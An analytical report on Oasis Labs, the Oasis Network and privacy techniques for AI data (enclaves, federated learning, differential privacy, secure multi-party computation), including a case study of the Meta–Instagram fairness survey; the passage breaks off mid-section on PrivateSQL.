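# Oasis Labs and privacy-preserving data governance for AI: promises, delivery and alternatives

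## What Oasis Labs promised and what became of it

Oasis Labs is a company in privacy-preserving data governance, the tools and rules that let one party compute on another's sensitive data without gaining free use of it. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, founded it in 2018. The same effort produced the Oasis Network, a public blockchain that has run since November 2020. The aim was to let people keep control of their data while others computed on it, including to train AI models.

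### The problem and the tools

A model that helps diagnose disease has to learn from patients' records, and a model that spots fraud has to learn from bank transactions. The usual way to supply such data is to send a copy, but the sender can't see what happens to it afterward. The recipient might train some other model on it, sell it or lose it to a thief. A contract against this is hard to enforce because misuse of a copy often leaves no trace where the data came from. Refusing to share data also does harm. Song told Henderson (2018), in *Startup Oasis Labs Raises $45M for Cloud Platform on Blockchain Architecture*, that users were losing control of their data, while medical researchers struggled to get the records they needed to look for cures.

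In a talk at Microsoft that August, *Towards secure, practical confidential computing with open source secure enclave*, Song (2018) distinguished three dangers: an untrusted program, untrusted machines and results that are themselves sensitive. She proposed automatic rewriting and verification for the program, secure computation for the machines, and differential privacy for the results. A remedy for one danger does little about the others, so even if nobody can see inside the computer, its output can still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

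Several techniques keep data hidden during computation. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that runs a program on data that the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read. Remote attestation is a statement signed by the hardware that a particular program is running inside a genuine enclave, which users can check before sending data. Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography instead of special hardware to let several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Federated learning trains one model across many data holders, who send model updates but keep their raw data.

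Song preferred enclaves because they were faster. She said fully homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, was about a million times slower than ordinary computation, and noted that multi-party computation needs many rounds of messages between the parties.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of a published result. Software usually achieves it by adding carefully sized random noise. A privacy budget is the total privacy loss allowed across all the questions asked of a dataset, and it is needed because answers that look harmless individually can be revealing when combined.

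None of this determines who may use the data. Oasis's answer starts with a ledger, or blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep, designed to stop anyone from quietly changing past entries. A ledger can govern the execution and stored state of a program, which is then called a smart contract. A data token is a tradable ledger entry that gives its holder the right to run certain computations on a dataset. A data trust addresses the same question through law. Its trustees decide how others may use the data and owe a duty to the people it concerns.

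The computers that keep a public ledger normally see everything on it, so it seems poorly suited to private data. Noah Johnson, a co-founder of Oasis Labs, addressed this problem in *Privacy-preserving Smart Contracts at Scale*, a talk at the 2018 Ethereum developer conference Devcon 4. He said existing platforms scaled poorly and required all data to be public. Oasis would separate computing from record-keeping, so that enclaves could do the private computing while the ledger kept the record.

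### The promises of 2018

On 9 July 2018 the company announced that it had raised $45 million. Oasis Labs (2018) said that its platform would "help users leverage and reclaim control over their data", and that it would bring machine learning to a blockchain. The company's backers included the venture fund a16z crypto, the investment firm Accel and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. SiliconANGLE's *Blockchain startup Oasis Labs raises $45M for ‘privacy-first’ cloud* (2018) reported that there were more than 70 investors and that the company meant to compete with Amazon's cloud business as well as Ethereum.

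According to De (2018), in *A16z Leads $45 Million Raise for Blockchain Startup Oasis Labs*, the money came from a private token pre-sale, so investors were paying for the future currency of a network that had not yet launched. They needed a public network with a token that people wanted to hold, whereas a hospital or a bank might have been content with privacy software without a currency.

Song told De that developers would be able to train and run models directly inside smart contracts while the data stayed private, at speeds "orders of magnitude greater than ethereum". The figures behind such claims came from Ekiden, a research system by the company's co-founders and other academics, which in one example handled 600 times Ethereum's throughput at a thousandth of the cost. That is a real gain, but Ethereum is so slow that a system could beat it by that margin and still be far too slow to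 train a useful machine learning model.

Song's Microsoft talk gave the clearest example of the intended use. Patients photograph their medical data, and an app processes the pictures and stores the data on Oasis. Researchers pay to have a model trained. A smart contract runs the training, the researchers receive the model, and the patients receive the payment. Henderson reported in July 2018 that doctors were already testing the unreleased platform with patients' data, but did not say how many. *Building a Secure Data Market on Blockchain* (Johnson, 2019) still presented such a market as something the technology could enable.

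These statements mix slogans with checkable claims. Five tests capture the checkable part:

1. Data stays hidden in use. Song told De that the network would verify transactions without its computers seeing sensitive data.
2. Results do not expose individuals. Song said that smart contracts would not leak private information, and that Oasis would offer differential privacy, building on a tool it had developed with Uber.
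3. People can set permission and withdraw it. Oasis Labs spoke of control in general and did not spell out withdrawal. It belongs in the test all the same, because people who can never take permission back are not much better off than those who click through a website's terms.
4. Outsiders can check compliance. Song promised that the system would enforce written privacy rules automatically, "without relying on any central party". If nobody outside can check this, users are back to trusting whoever runs the machines.
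5. Real machine learning runs on the system at scale. A demonstration is not enough here. Song's own phrase was "real-world applications including machine learning".

The promise of control lasted longest in the company's public statements. CFI.co's *Dawn of a New Age in Data Control* (2022) still introduced Song as chief executive of Oasis Labs and reported her view that users should own their data. It also quoted her hope that they would "get revenue from it". Earning revenue from data is separate from keeping it private, since data that earns its owner money can still leak.

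### Three bodies with one name

"Oasis" can mean any of three things, which causes much confusion. Oasis Labs is the company that made the 2018 announcement and has since built privacy products for business clients. The Oasis Protocol Foundation is a separate organisation that supports the public network, funds projects on it and sets much of its direction. The Oasis Network is the ledger and its token, ROSE. Many independent operators run the ledger. Jones (2026), in *Oasis Network (ROSE) Price Hits $0.0061 on Exchanges*, dates the token's launch to 17 November 2020.

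So a large firm's contract with Oasis Labs is not evidence that anyone uses the network, nor is heavy network activity evidence about the company's products.

In 2021 the Oasis Foundation set up a $160 million fund for projects on the network, as reported in Blockworks' *Oasis Foundation Launches $160M Fund for DeFi, NFTs, Metaverse and More*. Pantera and Electric Capital, which had both backed Oasis Labs in 2018, took part. Data governance and "data tokenization" were among the fund's priorities, but so were decentralised finance (DeFi, or trading and lending through smart contracts), collectible tokens and virtual worlds. Linda Lu, who ran the foundation's work with outside projects, said these areas had already shown strong momentum and counted more than 50 applications in the pipeline. Those applications were still only intentions, and the figure doesn't show how many involved personal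 data.

### What appeared, and who built it

The main products came out over about seven years, and they fall into two fairly separate lines.

- 2018: Ekiden, the research system that combined enclaves with a ledger, came from Oasis Labs' co-founders and outside academics.
- By 2021: Oasis Labs offered Parcel, a service for storing data, setting rules for its use and running permitted computations in enclaves, with a ledger that logs changes, as the investor DCVC describes it.
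- 2022: Oasis Labs worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on measuring the fairness of Meta's AI models without exposing people's data.
- August 2025: Sapphire, the network's environment for running Ethereum-style smart contracts on encrypted state, reached version 1.0 after a period of live use, according to Oasis Network Community's *Oasis Engineering Update*.
- By November 2025: ROFL (Runtime Offchain Logic), the network's framework for running larger programs, including AI applications, in enclaves outside the ledger, was live and had gained hosting for complete apps, as Oasis Network Community's *Oasis November '25* (2025) announced.
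- By November 2025: Oasis Labs was selling PrivateSQL, which adds differential privacy to database queries, through Google's cloud marketplace.

Oasis Labs moved from enclaves and a ledger towards privacy software for organisations that already hold data, with PrivateSQL the clearest example. It had set out to compete with the big cloud providers but ended up selling through one of them. This may well make business sense, and differential privacy was part of the plan from the start. But the customer has changed since 2018 from the person whose data is stored to the organisation that stores it.

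The network continued to build on enclaves and smart contracts. It still attracts some projects that share the aims of 2018. For example, Oasis lists Flashback Labs, which is building on ROFL so that people can own and earn from the data that trains AI models.

### The turn to consumer finance

In April 2026 Jernej Kos, who had worked on blockchain confidentiality since the project's Berkeley days, announced a change of strategy for the network and the foundation. In a statement that Oasis published, Kos wrote that the technology was mature and worked, but "what's been missing is that breakout application" to make its value tangible. The foundation would keep supporting outside developers but would now concentrate on building applications itself.

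This is about the best available evidence of demand for the network, because Kos had every reason to describe it favourably. The same motive calls for more caution about the statement's other claims, such as a clean security record. Kos presents privacy as the constant focus since 2018, and that continuity is real, but the statement doesn't mention machine learning or people's control over their personal data, so the focus is narrower than what was originally promised.

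The first product of the new strategy is Privana, a service for private cryptocurrency trading. It uses "key encumbrance", an idea from researchers at Cornell Tech. An enclave generates the secret key that controls a pool of money and never releases it, even to the owner. According to Oasis' *Privana*, users pay into a shared vault, and the enclave keeps track of each user's share. The enclave signs a trade only if it fits rules the user has set, such as an allowance of $500 limited to certain tokens or hours. Onlookers can see money leave the vault but not whose it was.

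The mechanism is close to what Song described for medical records, with a secret locked in an enclave and rules that govern its use, but here the secret is a key that controls money. Kos also advertised "full self-custody", which is hard to reconcile with a vault that Privana operates and an enclave that keeps the accounts. Users who can't hold the key depend on the enclave and its rules to withdraw their money.

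Kos called Privana live on 29 April. The same day, Oasis Network Community's *Privana Private DeFi Launch on Oasis* said the product wasn't live yet and invited members to join a waiting list. The community notice was right, and the public still could not use Privana nearly seven months later. Posts on the Oasis Network Community page as of 23 November 2026 describe internal testing, a short demonstration video and an early-access list, with Privana "rolling out soon".

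In the meantime, the product available to the public was a cycling game. The project sponsored Slovenia's cycling federation and ran a free contest to predict race results, which Oasis advertised as "powered by Oasis and Privana". The contest drew 15,310 sign-ups, of whom 5,801 made predictions, and an enclave picked the prize winners so that anyone could verify the draw. This was a reasonable use of the technology and reached people outside the cryptocurrency world, but it was very different from training models on medical records.

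The network's token, ROSE, had a total market value of $54.82 million on 13 September 2026, according to Wilder (2026) in *Oasis Network Trading 3.8% Lower Over Last 7 Days (ROSE)*. This value measures investors' demand for the token, not how well the network protects data.

### Oasis Labs and Dawn Song in late 2026

The company has been much quieter than the foundation. In November 2025, Oasis Labs' website described its mission as helping organisations to "unlock the value of data" while protecting privacy. The company offered PrivateSQL and privacy-preserving checks on AI models, and listed the Meta project and an identity-checking service for blockchain businesses as past work. There has been no sign of a new product since, and it is hard to tell how active the company still is.

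By late June 2026, Song was Meta's vice president of AI research (Chow, 2026, *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*; Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). That month she spoke publicly about AI agents that do economically valuable work. It is unclear whether she still has any role at Oasis Labs.

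## Computing on data that stays hidden: enclaves and federated learning

Oasis's approach to keeping data hidden during computation goes back to *Ekiden* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a design that separates computing from record-keeping because enclaves and ledgers have opposite weaknesses. An enclave can keep data secret, but the machine's owner can switch it off, disconnect it or feed it old data. A ledger is hard to stop or rewrite, but everyone can read it, and computing on it is very expensive. In August 2017, adding two numbers a million times on Ethereum cost $26.55, roughly a hundred million times the price on Amazon's cloud.

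### One request through Ekiden

Suppose a smart contract controls a set of patient records and allows ten questions about them in total. A researcher wants to ask one.

1. The researcher's computer encrypts the question with the contract's public key, which is on the ledger, and sends it to a compute node, a machine with an enclave.
2. The node fetches the contract's program and encrypted state from the ledger and loads them into the enclave. The state includes the number of questions so far.
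3. The enclave gets the decryption keys from a committee of other enclaves. It works out the answer, adds one to the count and encrypts the new state.
4. The hardware signs an attestation that this program produced this new state from that old one.
5. The computers that keep the ledger check the attestation without repeating the calculation. They accept the new state only if it extends the latest one on record, which they check by comparing a digital fingerprint of the old state.
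6. The researcher already has the answer in encrypted form. Once the ledger holds the new state, the enclave releases the key that opens it.

The ten-question limit depends on the last two steps. Without them, a dishonest operator could save a copy of the encrypted state while the count is zero, ask ten questions, then restart the enclave with the saved copy and ask ten more. The operator could repeat this indefinitely, even without being able to read or edit the copy. Attestation wouldn't prevent this, because the enclave is still running the right program on genuine hardware.

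With the ledger, the latest recorded state has a count of ten. The restarted enclave submits an update based on the old state, so the ledger's computers reject it and the answer stays locked. The operator might also show the enclave a fake ledger, so the enclave releases the key only after receiving proof that the real ledger has recorded the update.

Oasis' *Attestation Is not Enough* makes the same argument, using an old account balance instead of the question count. This is the best reason for putting a ledger in a privacy system, but it doesn't justify a token. A group of hospitals could keep such a ledger among themselves, and Ekiden was compatible with ledgers that only approved members run.

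Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that the design did not stop a contract from revealing secrets through its answers or bugs, and that it did not fully protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as a program's timing or pattern of memory use. They assumed that attackers could break into a small fraction of enclaves, so they split the long-term keys among committee members and changed the working keys regularly.

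### What the measurements cover

The test system had four ledger computers in Amazon's cloud and one compute node with a laptop processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. The 600-fold gain over Ethereum was for simple token transfers, which also had 400 times less delay.

This comparison favors Ekiden because it sets a four-computer ledger against a worldwide public network. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by artificially slowing their ledger. The number of transfers per second held up well because the enclave could keep working while the ledger caught up. But the researchers expected a larger group of ledger computers to take longer to confirm each request.

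The machine learning tests were small. One contract trained a credit-scoring model and another predicted heart disease. Both used public research datasets and added noise for differential privacy. A training call cost about a thousandth of a cent in computing, but no Ethereum figure was available for comparison because nobody had put a similar model there. Another contract predicted temperatures in several Berkeley buildings, using live sensor readings taken every 20 seconds.

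The Ekiden team estimated storage costs using a one-kilobyte model. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up two gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or two million times as much. Training a large one requires many graphics processors (GPUs) that constantly exchange data, and Ekiden used none. The experiments showed that private training of small models was practical and cheap in 2018, but they are almost no guide to how the design would perform with modern AI.

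### Sapphire and ROFL

Sapphire brings this design to the public network, where a contract can, for example, keep auction bids sealed. According to Oasis Network Community, Sapphire processed 102,000 transactions on its busiest day in July 2025. That averages about 1.2 a second, whereas Ekiden's designers had spoken of thousands a second. The shortfall probably reflects low demand more than limited capacity. The transaction count also doesn't show how many people were involved, since one automated program can send thousands of transactions.

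AI programs are too big for Sapphire, so Oasis provides ROFL to run them. A developer registers an application on the ledger, and a node starts it in an enclave. According to Oasis' *ELI5*, the application then creates keys for its attestation and follows the ledger through a light client, a small program that checks the ledger's records itself. Contracts on Sapphire can verify that a message came from the registered application.

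ROFL originally used Intel's SGX, which isolates a single program. In March 2025 Oasis added Intel's newer TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, so developers can run existing software without rewriting it. Oasis' *Introducing TDX Support for the ROFL Framework* (2025) concedes that TDX leaves more room for attacks, because there is more software to trust, and calls SGX "still the standard for security-critical applications".

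The state-reset problem can also affect ROFL applications that store data locally. According to Oasis' *Persistent Storage*, a ROFL application can keep encrypted files on the machine where it runs, which is particularly useful for caching, and can use Sapphire for data that must stay consistent across machines. Encryption doesn't stop an operator from restoring an older copy of the disk. A developer who wants to enforce a ten-question limit should therefore keep the count on Sapphire, because keeping it in a local file may lose the protection that Ekiden was built to give.

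The example in the same guide runs a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, far larger than anything in the Ekiden tests but far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Larger models need GPUs that can attest to their own state. In an undated announcement of a partnership with the computing network io.net, Oasis said full support for these GPUs was still in progress.

There is little evidence that people use AI on ROFL. The best-documented project is WT3, an automated trading agent. Its code is public, and Oasis' *WT3 (Wolf of Trading Tokens in TEE)* describes hourly trading inside a TDX enclave. But the $100,000 it was to trade with came from the Oasis Protocol Foundation, according to Oasis' *Introducing WT3*, so WT3 is a demonstration by the network's own backers and provides little evidence of outside demand. When ROFL launched in July 2025, The Daily Hodl (2025) named one other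 early builder, Zeph, an AI companion service that uses enclaves to keep users' conversations private. Oasis also lists PawPad, for private trading agents, and Plurality, for private identity and AI training. None of these announcements includes usage figures. Flashback Labs' plan, which is closest to the promise of 2018, has also only been announced so far.

### When the hardware fails

All of this depends on enclaves keeping data secret. In 2022 researchers disclosed ÆPIC, a flaw in some Intel processors that could expose leftover data from inside an enclave. Intel fixed it with an update to the processor's built-in code. Oasis responded that only nodes on certain committees could obtain Sapphire's keys, and that it limited those committees to trusted partners. It also said that nodes had to renew their attestations regularly, so unpatched machines would drop out. These precautions were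 sensible, but they made privacy depend partly on who chose the partners, although Song had promised a system with no central party to rely on.

Three attacks from autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, are much harder to fix. In each, someone with physical access to a server puts a small device between its memory and its motherboard. When newer server processors encrypt memory, the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled text. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit these repetitions to recover secrets, including the keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key can forge a statement that a program is running in an enclave when it is running unprotected.

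Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 line as affected. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the TEE.fail device they built at under $1,000, where earlier work had cited about $170,000. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check for protected GPUs while running the work without protection, so the problem directly affects AI computing.

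Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both regard attacks that need physical access as outside what their products are meant to withstand. This position is defensible for a company that rents machines in a guarded data centre. The attacker must also control the operating system, according to the account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). An intruder would find it hard to get both kinds of access, but an operator who owns the server already has them, and on a public network the operator is the person users need protection from.

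Oasis replied to Battering RAM and WireTap within days, saying that the attacks had no effect on it. It gave three main reasons:

- The key manager and Sapphire run on the first version of SGX, which encrypts memory differently. Chuang and colleagues support this point, describing the server version as a step back from the older design. But the older design covered at most 512 megabytes of protected memory. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 750 megabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so the safer hardware is too small for it.
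- A stolen attestation key isn't enough to join the committees that hold encryption keys. Key managers need approval through the network's governance, and Sapphire nodes must be validators with at least 5 million ROSE staked. This is a real barrier, but at the price of $0.0061 that Jones reported in 2026, the stake is worth only about $30,500.
- Transaction keys last for a short period, after which the system erases them. This protects old transactions. It doesn't protect the data that a contract holds now, which the enclave must still be able to decrypt.

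The reply is fairly convincing for Sapphire, but it doesn't mention ROFL and it came out before TEE.fail. ROFL applications can run on TDX, which TEE.fail broke, and Oasis' *Runtime Off-Chain Logic (ROFL)* advertises a "permissionless pool" of nodes. Oasis also opened a marketplace where operators rent out TDX machines (Oasis, 2025). A determined operator could plausibly read the data of an application on such a machine. The governance rules for Sapphire's key holders wouldn't prevent that, because a running application has to have its own data and keys in memory. ROFL is the part of the network that can run AI, and it is also the part most exposed to the new attacks.

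An attestation identifies a type of processor and the software on it but gives no evidence of where the machine is (Rezabek, 2026). Oasis has taken a step towards closing this gap by joining an alliance that tries to supply that evidence (iExec, *Proof of Cloud*). For now, the alliance relies on people to vouch that a particular machine belongs to a particular provider. Its planned automatic checks aren't running yet, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a rival enclave network.

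The same overview describes a deeper problem with spreading private data over many independent operators. If several of them run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong answer, so extra operators make the result more reliable. But every operator whose machine holds a secret is another person who might steal it. The engineer found that every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already screened its operators or began to do so. That is a considerable retreat for projects whose selling point was that anyone could take part.

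### Checking large companies' services without a token

If operators need screening anyway, a large cloud company may do the job as well as a network with its own currency. Its data centres have guards and access controls, which make an attack like TEE.fail much harder. Providers differ in what customers can check. Amazon's Nitro enclaves produce a single signed document that anyone can verify, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, and customers have to trust Amazon to sign truthfully. Microsoft certifies that a machine is in its facilities, but outsiders can't match the protective software running there to the code Microsoft has published. Google's standard Intel-based service lets customers check the hardware and the firmware's fingerprint, but Google doesn't sign anything showing that the machine is in a Google building. According to the Ritual engineer, customers of all three still have to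 trust the company.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, goes further than those general computing services. Apple publishes its server software in a log that it can add to but can't delete from unnoticed. A user's phone sends requests only to servers that attest to running software in that log. Outside researchers can inspect the published software for ways it might leak data. The servers are also supposed to keep nothing after answering, so an operator would have no old state to restore.

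This allows a good deal of checking without a token. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware and its control of the buildings, and Apple alone decides what the service does. A shared ledger is better when several organisations that distrust one another need a lasting record, such as a running count of questions. A private conversation with an AI model needs no such record, so it is hard to see what a token would add.

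### Federated learning

In standard federated learning, a central server sends a model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records and returns only the changed parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The server averages them and sends out the improved model for another round.

The average gives more weight to hospitals with more records. If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ records and returns the value *w*ₖ for some parameter, the new value is

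*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … ).

Suppose one hospital has 100 records and returns 0.8, while another has 300 and returns 0.4. Weighting by number of records gives a new value of (100 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.4) / 400 = 200 / 400 = 0.5, whereas a plain average would give 0.6. The weighting makes sense if the hospitals have similar patients, but if the smaller one treats a different population, the shared model may work poorly for its patients.

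Each hospital relies on its own security to protect its records, so a broken enclave elsewhere can't expose them. But it has to trust the server's operator not to pry into the updates, and the other hospitals not to send faulty or malicious ones. Attestation could show that a hospital ran the agreed training program, but ordinary federated learning has no such check. Federated learning also gives the model to every participant, which is awkward for a company that wants to keep its model secret. An enclave can in principle hide the data from the model's owner and the model from the data's owners.

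The updates can reveal patients' data. Suppose a hospital trains a simple model, which predicts risk as *a* × age + *b* × blood pressure + *c*, for one step on a single patient. The standard training method changes *c* by an amount that depends on the size of the error, *a* by that amount times the patient's age, and *b* by that amount times the patient's blood pressure. If the server receives changes of 0.001 in *c*, 0.06 in *a* and 0.15 in *b*, it can divide the changes in *a* and *b* by the change in *c* to find that the patient is 60 and has a blood pressure of 150. Recovering the data is harder when the hospital trains on many patients at once or uses a larger model, but researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from the updates of neural networks.

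Federated learning has a stronger record of real use than AI on ROFL. Google began testing it on Gboard, its phone keyboard, in 2017. In a study published in 2022, 71 sites used scans from 6,314 patients to train a model to outline brain tumours, without pooling the scans.

The two approaches also work together. In 2025 Google described a system for finding new words that people type on Gboard. Phones encrypt their data and send it to enclaves, which process it only with programs listed in a public log. Users still have to trust the enclave hardware, but no longer the server that combines the contributions. Google also adds noise to the results, because a rare word could identify the person who typed it.

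## Limiting what results reveal: differential privacy and secure computation

A hospital could run every calculation inside a flawless enclave and still expose its patients through the results. Suppose a researcher asks how many patients on a ward have HIV and gets 12. The next day, after one patient goes home, the researcher asks again and gets 11. If they know who left, they can infer that patient's diagnosis from the two totals without seeing any individual records.

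Trained models have a similar weakness, because they can memorise unusual passages from their training data. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, just by querying it. Enclaves or federated learning alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the data came from the finished model.

### Differential privacy

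Differential privacy limits such leaks by making results slightly random. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one person's data. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Here exp(ε) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power ε (epsilon). When ε is 0.5, exp(ε) is about 1.65, so one person's data can make any result at most 65% more likely. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

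One person can change the number of HIV patients by at most 1, so the count has a "sensitivity" of 1. The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by epsilon (ε). With ε = 0.5, the scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2, the standard deviation is about 2.8, and the noise stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. The researcher might now see 14 one day and 9 the next, and couldn't tell whether the patient who left had HIV.

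Repeated queries weaken this protection. Under basic composition, the simplest way of adding up privacy losses, ten such queries have a total privacy loss of up to ε = 5, and exp(5) is about 148. Someone who asked the same question ten times could average the answers and cut the standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.9. Keeping the total at 0.5 would limit each query to 0.05, which raises the standard deviation of each answer to about 28. Enforcing a privacy budget therefore requires a reliable record of past queries, so the state-reset problem matters here too.

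Accuracy also depends on who adds the noise. In the central model, a trusted party holds the real data and adds noise to the results. In the local model, each person's answer gets its own noise before anyone collects it. *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (Steinke, 2020) notes that the local model is much less accurate or needs much more computation. If 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question at ε = 0.5, the error in the count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 in the central model and about 200 with the usual local method, which flips some answers at random.

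Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning about a group and using that knowledge to make inferences about its members. For example, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a common way to estimate race in the US, combines a person's surname with the make-up of their neighbourhood. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* discusses a test on about 5.8 million North Carolina voters, in which such predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the 2010 census data. The essay argues that if this kind of inference were a privacy violation, science would be a privacy attack. That seems right as a matter of definition, but it won't reassure someone whose lender has correctly guessed their race.

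### What the noise costs

An error of 2.8 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but can make a count of 5 useless. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which fairness measurements were reliable with 1,000 people when ε was about 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 when ε was about 0.05. Fairness checks are often meant for small minorities, whose numbers the noise distorts most.

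The US Census Bureau faced this problem when it applied differential privacy to the 2020 census. Tumult Labs' *Differentially private algorithms for detailed race and ethnicity in the 2020 census* reports that tables crossing detailed racial and tribal categories with small areas were especially hard, and describes the company's method for producing them. Critics worried about redistricting. Computer scientist Jessica Hullman summarised a study that found the noise could make it harder to draw electoral districts that meet legal standards such as equal population.

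The Bureau chose a total epsilon of 19.61 for the redistricting data. In the worst case, that lets one person's data change the probability of a result by a factor of over 300 million. Actual protection is usually much better, but the figure shows how much formal privacy an agency may give up to keep its statistics usable.

To train a model privately, the software caps how far any one example can shift the model's parameters at each step, then adds noise to the combined change. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained this way from the start, with ε of at most 2 and a very small allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Google reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, a large gap in such a fast-moving field. The guarantee also covers passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words)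 rather than people, so the model may still reveal a fact that appears in many passages.

### The Instagram survey

Oasis Labs' best-documented work in this area is the survey system it designed with Meta. Meta wanted to check whether its products treated people of different races differently, but it didn't collect users' race. Its head of civil rights, Roy Austin (2021), in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, proposed two remedies: estimates from BISG and a voluntary survey using secure multi-party computation. The survey began in July 2022. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes the procedure:

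1. Some Instagram users in the US saw an invitation. Those who accepted got a random identifier and went to a one-question survey run by the polling company YouGov.
2. YouGov stored each answer under the random identifier without knowing whose account it was. Meta knew which account went with which identifier, but not the answer.
3. YouGov split every answer into shares and sent them to several outside institutions, called facilitators.
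4. Meta chose something to measure, such as a model's score for each respondent. It encrypted the scores and sent them to the facilitators under the same identifiers.
5. The facilitators combined the shares with the encrypted scores, added noise for differential privacy and returned the result.
6. Meta decrypted one number, the noisy total for the group it had asked about.

The splitting in step 3 is called additive secret sharing. Suppose Ana belongs to the group, which the system records as 1. YouGov picks 37 and 82 at random and chooses 84 as the third share, because 37 + 82 + 84 = 203, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Someone who holds only 37 and 82 learns nothing about whether Ana belongs, because a third share of 84 would mean yes, 83 would mean no, and the first two shares don't indicate which it is.

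The facilitators can still calculate with the shares. Suppose Ben is outside the group, so his answer is 0, which is split into 55, 20 and 26. The model's scores are 4 for Ana and 7 for Ben. Each facilitator multiplies its share of each person's answer by that person's score, adds the products and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.

| Facilitator | Ana's share × 4 | Ben's share × 7 | Sum | Remainder |
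|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 × 4 = 148 | 55 × 7 = 385 | 533 | 28 |
| B | 82 × 4 = 328 | 20 × 7 = 140 | 468 | 64 |
| C | 84 × 4 = 336 | 26 × 7 = 182 | 518 | 13 |

The remainders add up to 105, which leaves 4. This is the correct total for the group, which consists of Ana's score alone. This simplified example uses small numbers and no noise. In the real system, the facilitators couldn't read the scores either. Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* lists homomorphic encryption, which allows this kind of arithmetic on encrypted numbers, among the system's techniques.

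Secret sharing doesn't protect Ana from a badly chosen question. Meta could give her a score of 1 and everyone else 0, so the total would be her answer. Noise hides a difference of 1, but if Meta gave Ana a score of a million, the same noise would be far too small to hide her answer. Oasis Labs also lists zero-knowledge range proofs, which could block such an oversized score by showing whether an encrypted number lies within agreed limits without revealing the number.

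### Whom respondents had to trust

Meta had the identities and YouGov had the answers, so together they could have linked answers to accounts. YouGov was to delete its raw data after 30 days, so this risk should have been temporary. The facilitators could keep their shares for longer, but Instagram (2022) said they would delete these shares on request.

The four facilitators were Northeastern University, Texas Southern University, the University of Central Florida and Oasis Labs itself. All four would have had to pool their shares to rebuild the answers, and they would still have needed Meta to match the answers to accounts. Oasis Labs both built the system and held some of the data, which is a little uncomfortable, but it couldn't read any answers without the universities. Respondents also had to trust the facilitators to add the right amount of noise. Meta's announcement doesn't give the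 epsilon, so respondents couldn't judge from it how strong the protection was.

This is a good design for the task. It doesn't depend on keys hidden in a processor, so an attack like TEE.fail wouldn't break it. The usual objection to secure multi-party computation is its high overhead, which De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) find still limits its use, especially where it must withstand participants who break the rules. But adding up scores is about the easiest use for it, and training a large model this way would be much harder.

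The survey didn't need a blockchain either, and Meta's description doesn't mention one. Even Oasis Labs' press release mentions blockchain only in its general description of the company.

### What came of it

Song called the survey "an unprecedented use of such cutting-edge cryptographic techniques", and Oasis Labs says the system can handle measurements for millions of users, but it's unclear how many people answered. In January 2023, Meta (2023) reported the launch but no fairness result. *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023), published that March, doesn't include the survey in its highlights. Meta doesn't appear to have published a response count, a finding or an end date.

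Meta later broke up its Responsible AI team, which had helped run the project, according to a report in The Information relayed by TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development*. Austin left in January 2025 (Axios, 2025). These events make a late publication less likely, though neither proves that the survey had stopped.

Meta did allow outside checks on a different system, which is designed to make the audience for housing ads match the people eligible to see them. This system uses BISG estimates rather than the survey. Under a settlement with the US Justice Department, the consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed Meta's report for the last four months of 2023 and verified that Meta had met the relevant targets for sex and estimated race. The most likely reason for the difference is that the settlement required this review, while Meta ran the survey voluntarily.

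### PrivateSQL and BMW

Oasis Labs was selling PrivateSQL through Google's marketplace by November 2025, so it is at least a finished product. Companies query their databases in the language SQL, and PrivateSQL addresses the difficulty that one customer may appear in many rows. If a customer has taken 50 trips, removing that customer changes the number of trips by 50. The software must then add 50 times as much noise as it would for a count of customers, or cap the trips it counts per person, which makes the total too low.

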